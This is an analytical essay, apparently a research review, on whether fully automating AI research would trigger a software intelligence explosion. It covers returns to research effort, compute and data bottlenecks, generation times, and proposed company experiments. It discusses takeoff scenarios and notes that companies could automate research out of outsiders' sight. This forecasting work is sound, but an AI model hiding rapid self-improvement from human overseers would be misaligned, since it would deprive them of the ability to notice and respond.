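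The best evidence would come from experiments inside a company. The company could assign whole research projects at random to teams with and without AI, give each team the same compute for experiments, and measure how much the resulting methods improve a model. The teams would have to avoid sharing code and results, or the AI's work would help both groups. Timing individual tasks is not enough, because time saved on a task may not lead to better models.

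A company would lose a lot of research by taking AI away from half its researchers if AI really does make them ten times as productive. A less disruptive trial would give every team AI but randomly delay some teams' access to the newest model. This would directly measure the first stage of Davidson's loop, which is how much extra research labour a given rise in capability produces. The company could then repeat the trial with more experiment compute for some teams, to see whether better AI helps more when researchers can test more of its ideas.

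## When would AI-run research keep accelerating?

Whether research would keep accelerating once AI does all of it depends partly on how fast the research workforce grows compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. We couldn't settle the question even with a precise measure of how much AI helps research today. Extending the trend of recent years to predict steady progress leaves out this comparison, and so does arguing that progress must explode because AI improving AI is a feedback loop.

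### Why a trend or a feedback loop is not enough

Human researchers produced most of the trends that forecasters extend, and the number of researchers grew every year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. By comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. If AI companies had stopped hiring, their progress would probably have slowed.

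Once AI can do all of the research, a company can expand its research workforce by getting more chips or making its software more efficient. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

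Extending the old trend past full automation assumes that the AI workforce will grow as fast as the human one did, which would be a coincidence. The AI workforce could grow faster, or more slowly if chips are scarce and software is hard to improve. Past progress therefore doesn't imply steady progress under full automation.

A feedback loop alone doesn't show that AI-run research would keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and that AI has had them for a long time. Better chips run better chip-design tools, for example, yet Chan and colleagues note that maintaining the pace of progress in computer hardware takes far more researchers than it used to.

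A feedback loop can also fade out. Suppose one year's worth of progress makes AI good enough to add another half a year's worth, which then adds a quarter, and so on. The total is only two years' worth. If each round added as much as the one before, progress would continue without fading, and if each added more, it would accelerate. AI improves AI in all three cases, so we can't infer which one we are in just from the fact that the loop exists.

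### The condition for acceleration

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The letters have different meanings here than in the scaling law. A is software efficiency, or how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. L is research labour, and δ is a constant.

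The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, so it doubles the pace if λ is 1 but raises it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that λ might be low because two teams that independently write the same paper achieve hardly more than one team would.

The exponent β describes fishing-out, meaning that researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

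growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If labour stays fixed, every doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress, and steady growth requires a workforce that keeps expanding.

Full automation changes what L is. If AI supplies all the labour, then labour equals compute times efficiency, L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

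growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

A software intelligence explosion runs on a fixed stock of chips, so C is constant. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. If r equals 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

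If efficiency and labour both grew at constant rates in the past, the ratio r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. An r above 1 means that efficiency grew faster than the number of people working on it. If those people are then replaced by AI, whose effective numbers grow in step with efficiency, the workforce grows faster than before and progress speeds up.

Papers define r differently. Here it always means λ/β, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the whole exponent on A after automation, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

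### Six doublings

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly it accelerates. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes twelve.

| Doubling | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
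| 3 | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 24.0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Total | about 105 | 72 | about 52 |

Efficiency rises 64-fold in every column. In the accelerating case this takes more than four years, and by the end progress is only twice as fast as at the start. So even with r above 1, people could have years to notice a takeoff.

If r is below 1, acceleration can't sustain itself, but takeoff could still be fast, because automation could bring a large one-time increase in labour before the slowdown sets in. Suppose that automation cuts the time for the first doubling of efficiency from twelve months to one, and that λ − β is −0.2. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, so the pace falls back to one doubling a year after about 18 doublings, which take a little over six years. Efficiency would rise about 260,000-fold in that time, compared with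 roughly 75-fold at the old pace.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI software. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and compared it with estimates of how fast each field's algorithms had improved. If research labour doubles and efficiency quadruples, for instance, r is 2. The table adds an earlier estimate for computer chess, which Tadepalli includes in a comparison of published figures. The intervals are 90% for the three AI fields and 95% for chess.

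| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant of the four fields, but this is a single estimate based on one way of counting research.

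Chan and colleagues calculated what the first three estimates would mean for the pace of progress. Averaged across the fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or around 17 months.

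The result depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, but it should make progress less than twice as fast because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ord and Tadepalli both take λ to be at most 1. With the same r and λ set to 1, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17, which is not a large change.

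The value of r matters much more. With λ still at 1, an r of 1.1 would delay the tenfold pace to about five and a half years. All of these calculations also assume that r stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, slows progress. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve without limit.

### Why the estimates are fragile

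Nobody has measured r for research run by AI. The estimates come from a few fields in which people did the research. These estimates rely on guesses about both the inputs and the outputs.

Paper counts miss ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that technique drew heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill could have added computer vision papers, but most of those have nothing to do with language models. If the work they left out grew more slowly than the work they counted, total input grew more slowly than they assumed, and the true r is higher than they estimated.

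The choice of input can move r across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Training efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms, and staff at about 0.85. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 1.3. If compute spending also counts as a research input, the combined input grew at about 1.15, and r is just under 1.

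Their measure of output is no better. They had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they assumed constant progress. That assumption is hard to defend for a period when reasoning models arrived.

The estimates also come from years in which training compute grew very quickly, and some algorithms, such as the transformer behind today's language models, bring large gains only when training compute is plentiful. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from bigger computers, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

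Another limitation is that the estimates for AI use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, which depends on inference efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to run a trained model. The two kinds of efficiency may not respond to research effort in the same way.

Finally, the equation may not hold for sudden, very large increases in inputs. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year. Suppose a company went from 5,000 researchers to Chan and colleagues' 20 million at once. With λ at 1, progress would become 4,000 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take 4.5 months would take about 50 minutes. This is absurd, since researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Ho and Whitfill say that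 even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

Feedback therefore implies self-sustaining acceleration only if r is above 1 and stays there. The evidence makes this plausible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put r between 1 and 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison. But the uncertainty about how to measure r is at least as large as the distance between r and 1.

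### More researchers or better ones?

The basic model treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so enough mediocre ones can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. His model separates improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, which is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can already do.

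Sustained acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Each has its own return, which works like r and has to be above 1. If only efficiency rises, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability rises, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks.

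For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His figure for efficiency growth combines four sources, with half of the weight on the first. Dividing each of them separately by the same growth in staff shows how much the result depends on the choice:

| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | Return it implies |
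|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to pretrain a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Algorithms that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

If most past efficiency gains came from algorithms that work only with growing amounts of compute, the last row is the best guide to what software could do alone, and there would be no explosion.

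Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to better software. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

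The return on capability partly depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. No one has estimated this for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of the wider economy. If tasks couldn't make up for one another at all, the return would fall to about 1.35, which is still enough for research to keep accelerating. The estimate of how much work lies in long tasks is also weak, since it rests on just 15 tasks of more than four hours. If that estimate also took the least favourable value in Tadepalli's range, the return would be only about 0.5.

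Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence. The return on capability was above 1 in 85% of them, the return on efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he used his judgment to set the ranges from noisy data about the past.

The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure this rate, because they know how much compute their models need for a given task and how that has changed over time.

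The model may understate the chance of acceleration. If AI could choose research directions better than any person, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at a task people already do. If excellent judgment is worth far more than extra labour, the model leaves out much of its effect.

### What if some tasks always need people?

A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that some research tasks will be hard to automate and will slow down the rest. Amdahl's law supports this objection if the share of the work left to people stays fixed.

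But the limit on the speed-up rises as that share shrinks. If people do 10% of the work this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after, the maximum speed-up goes from 10 to 20 to 40. Research can keep accelerating without becoming fully automated if people's share keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli's model works this way, since people always have something left to do in it.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of the whole economy. Research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, so better software helps chip designers and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly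 enough. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years.

That simulation also includes gains in other sectors and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for, so it does not show that software alone would be enough to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three loops separately. It gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. But the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also slower, because new chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

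Automation has so far advanced fast enough to make the fixed-share objection unconvincing. But the remaining tasks, such as deciding which research is worth doing, may differ in kind from those AI already does. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow things down. The argument that bottlenecks will prevent an explosion and the argument that AI will cause one by soon doing 95% of the work both depend on how fast the last few percent will shrink, which is unknown.

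### Faster and faster without reaching infinity

In the accelerating column of the table of doublings, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 93 months in total. Efficiency would grow without limit as that date approached, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation could still accurately describe a long stretch of progress before it stops holding.

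Growth can be faster than any exponential without having a vertical asymptote. For example, if the rate of progress is proportional to A × log(A) instead of to a power of A, efficiency grows as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord's analysis therefore counts against some people's inference that an accelerating trend is heading for an asymptote, and against others' inference that there can be no explosion because infinity is impossible.

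That case needs a rather particular formula. A more general reason is that the equation assumes each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to develop an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work, which takes what Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, however large, so the total by that date is also finite.

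A vertical asymptote is possible only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit within two years. If they instead take one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the generation time still approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. When the generation time does shrink quickly enough, the gain from each generation can stay constant and still produce an asymptote.

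Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers run on computers whose speed doubles in two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling must take at least three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed continues to grow 16-fold a year, compared with about 40% a year at the original pace.

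Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which the three-month minimum rules out. Chan and colleagues use it for compressing years of advances into months or less, which happens here because two years' worth of progress at the original rate now takes three months. Anyone who has to respond to the change needs to know about this kind of explosion, even if AI can't reach a singularity.

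Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time shrinks and the growth rate climbs. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on what it can do. If so, measuring r during the second phase could correctly show that progress is accelerating, but not when the acceleration will stop.

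A sharp rise in METR's time horizon would not show that AI research was about to speed up sharply. The horizon would become infinite if a model were perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's suite, but that model might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

Measurements over a limited period can't show whether an explosion is under way unless we assume a particular formula. A capability that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would look as if it were heading for infinity, but it would never get there if the pattern continued. Ord treats returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests watching how those returns change and how far the generation time can fall. Companies already know their generation times, and Ord proposes that governments consider requiring them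 to report these, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

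## Could limits on compute, data or time stop the acceleration?

AI systems that do research need chips to run on, chips for experiments, data for training new models, and time for the training to finish. The rule that research keeps accelerating when r is above 1 assumes none of these runs short. Tadepalli, for example, says his model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

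Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, because many algorithms help more when companies use more compute, and finding them takes compute too. People who treat compute and algorithms as separate contributions reach opposite conclusions about takeoff. Some argue that AI improved because companies used more compute, and that takeoff will therefore be slow, since the supply of chips grows slowly. Others argue that most progress is algorithmic, so a shortage of chips wouldn't matter.

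### How much of the progress came from compute?

We can divide the growth in effective compute between hardware and software by comparing the logarithms of their annual growth factors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better software, including better data and post-training, cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year. Software would then account for about 62% of the growth in effective compute. But the 80% interval for software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which gives a share of 33% to 73%.

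The interval is wide because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used, and they know even less about compute for post-training. The statistical methods also rely on strong assumptions. One estimate assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

Anthropic has better data on its own models, and its cofounder Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of their recent growth in capability. This fits the company's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure includes post-training. A reply there points out that the largest models may still have used more.

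Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because a company can use a lot of compute to find a better training method, then train the final model with little. People often cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with few chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the model's final training run at 2.8 million GPU-hours, but that figure doesn't include the experiments that came first.

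Much of what people call algorithmic progress may also come from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their yearly figure for both together implies a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they combined several improvements, so a total calculated from separately measured gains can be much too high.

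Patel and Han warn that this comparison undervalues recipes. Many of the best recipes made very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and a test on small models can't measure that benefit.

### Algorithms that need scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of an algorithm that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The algorithm seems to contribute a factor of 1.1 if a company adopts it before scaling up, and a factor of 4 if the company scales up first. The company ends up with the same model either way, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the algorithm and the added compute.

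Gundlach and colleagues argue that real progress was mostly like this. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and added published estimates for others, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data.

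A company that kept using transformers on larger and larger computers would have recorded rising efficiency compared with LSTMs, even if it had discovered nothing new. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would disappear.

However, Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10^17 operations, so their result for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily than algorithms that need scale do.

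To the extent that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, estimates of r are too high, and Davidson suggests a correction. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms seem to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations, matching it with the 2025 algorithms might take 2.5 × 10^25. The gain at fixed compute would then be 2.5-fold, which would lower r by about a quarter, from the central estimate of 1.89 for language models to about 1.4.

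Davidson thinks the real correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, during which compute doesn't grow much. This supports a small correction to companies' private figures, but the published estimates of r use data from many years, so they could need a larger one. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Davidson considered the case where holding training compute constant halves the rate of algorithmic progress. That would put r for language models at about 0.95, just below the threshold.

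### Can more researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

A company with plenty of researchers but few chips could try to compensate by designing its experiments more carefully. Whether this would work depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how strongly companies shift from one to the other when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra labour can largely make up for missing compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more compute.

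Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental prices. They then measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

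Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. But this estimate assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful every year. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

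The two versions give opposite answers because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This suggests that compute was replacing something else if its cost was falling, but that nothing could replace it if its cost was rising.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption means every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so one of the two inputs never varies in the data. In the first version, one alternative method of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

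The table shows how much difference the elasticity makes. It gives the increase in effective research effort when labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed, assuming that both initially matter equally. The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Epoch AI has used as an analogy, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

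| Elasticity | 4 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 2.3 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 (the dividing line) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.89 (raw compute, other prices) | 1.9 | 7.2 | 29 |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0 (frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity is above 1, research accelerates as long as r is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, research accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of the research budget is above 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, which brings this product below 1 for all three of their central estimates of r. If the elasticity is below 1, acceleration could continue indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

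Takeoff could still be fast if the elasticity is below 1. In the table's model, effective research effort can rise at most 5-fold if the elasticity is 0.7, and about 270-fold if it is 0.89. Even a 5-fold increase could initially produce five years of progress in one year.

The right version of the estimate depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the best algorithms may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries them at large scale. In Davidson's example, a researcher working at 10^20 operations could easily overlook a 1.1x gain, and a single test at 10^25 would use as much compute as 100,000 small ones. However, Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments were tiny and still showed the transformer's advantage growing with scale. They knew what to look for, but AI researchers could routinely check whether an idea's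 advantage grows with scale. Chan and colleagues say there isn't enough data to settle how far researchers can trust small experiments.

### How fast can compute grow?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, formalize the argument that slower growth in compute means slower progress. Because compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. But their model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it can't be evidence against one.

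Compute is also growing quickly by most standards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so in principle they could have used three to five times as much with existing chips.

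Research compute may already explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. His formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both had grown 1.9-fold, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 1.4 times as fast. AI would then account for a little under half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from the company's incentives, so the calculation shows how much METR's figure could change but doesn't establish what happened.

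Even people who expect an intelligence explosion think compute affects its timing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that the explosion would come a year later if companies limited research on more capable models to 15% of their compute from January 2027.

Slow growth in chips implies a slow takeoff only if labour is a poor substitute for experiments and the speed-up available before experiments run short is small. Compute matters even if most progress is algorithmic, because companies use compute to find algorithms, and some of the most important ones help only at scale.

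### Waiting for training runs

Some delays remain even with more chips. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much this limits progress. If each new generation of AI needed such a run, Ord's generation time would be at least three months, and there could be at most four generations a year, however many AI researchers a company had.

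Developers can get around the limit set by long training runs by improving a model after pretraining, as OpenAI did when it got from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. They can also make training more efficient. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, a company could train an equally capable model in about nine days instead of three months, or keep the three-month run and get a better model. It can't use the whole gain for both, so shorter cycles tend to bring smaller improvements. Even with three-month runs, four generations a year could make for a fast takeoff if each brought as much progress as several years used to.

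### Running out of data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Software progress eases this limit because it includes learning more from the same data. Companies also increasingly train on synthetic data, which models produce. This has worked in maths and programming, where a computer can check the results. Parts of AI research are similar, since an agent can change a training method and measure whether it helps. In biology, feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments.

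Data quality may be a bigger problem than quantity. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for demonstrations, but both methods rely on work that people can already do. Forethought argues that AI beyond human level would have to create better data than any that exists, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model on the result. There would also be little training data about new methods. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of posts and programs, but a method that AI invented last week might have a single write-up.

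Forethought concludes that data problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. For example, if successive steps would have taken 12, 10 and 8.3 months, and data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 15 and 12.5 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the delay grows from 50% to 80% to 116%, every step takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Nobody has measured whether the percentage delay would stay constant.

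Patel and Han's result makes the limit on data more important. Most of the datasets they tested were better selections from the same collection of web pages, and companies can only improve a fixed collection so much. But they also report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could speed up this kind of work by training small models on different data and comparing the results.

### Experiments that could settle it

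Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. This would directly test whether good researchers can manage with fewer experiments.

Companies could also vary the amount of AI labour, but they would need a large change to estimate the elasticity. In the table, four times the labour raises research effort by a factor of 2.3 if the elasticity is 2.58 and 1.8 if it is 0.7, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy trial. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 35 and 3.7. A company couldn't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could give some teams 100 times as many AI agents as others.

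A second experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. A company could collect the changes that helped at 10^21 operations and see how many still help at 10^23 and 10^25. If nearly all do, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and the elasticity of zero is probably too pessimistic. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that change the data and the algorithms separately, as Patel and Han did, but at larger scale.

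Davidson's correction to r would take less compute to measure, since it requires training this year's algorithms with last year's compute. Companies could also publish how they divide their compute between experiments, training and running AI researchers. Anthropic has proposed sharing figures on compute allocation, and these could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research always gets a third as much compute as training. Tests at the largest scales will be the hardest to arrange, because only a few companies have enough chips for them, and each test would take up chips that the company could use for its next model.

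## Does fast progress in AI mean fast change in the world?

Even if AI research faced no shortage of compute, data or time, it would directly produce only better AI. Hospitals, factories and governments would still have to put it to use, which Davidson expected to take about three times as long as the rise in capability. Researchers' forecasts are also less stable when they include deployment. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour moved by 48 years in a single year, from 2164 to 2116, while the date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved by 13 years.

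Some people wrongly expect rapid economic change because AI test scores are rising fast, and others wrongly conclude from ordinary productivity figures that takeoff must be slow.

### Three kinds of evidence from 2026

AI has changed mathematics very quickly. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis.

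The effect on the rest of science is more mixed. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

Any effect of AI on the economy as a whole is hard to see. US output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the long-run average (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

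Much of the difference between mathematics and other sciences comes from the cost of checking. OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to work on, according to Mowshowitz, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. If checking each attempt costs $10, each success costs about $110. If each attempt needs a $100,000 laboratory test, each success costs over a million dollars. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where candidate solutions can be checked almost for free, and biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive, and settles only part of the question.

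### What ordinary productivity figures can hide

A takeoff in capability could be well under way before it affected national output. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that the companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it.

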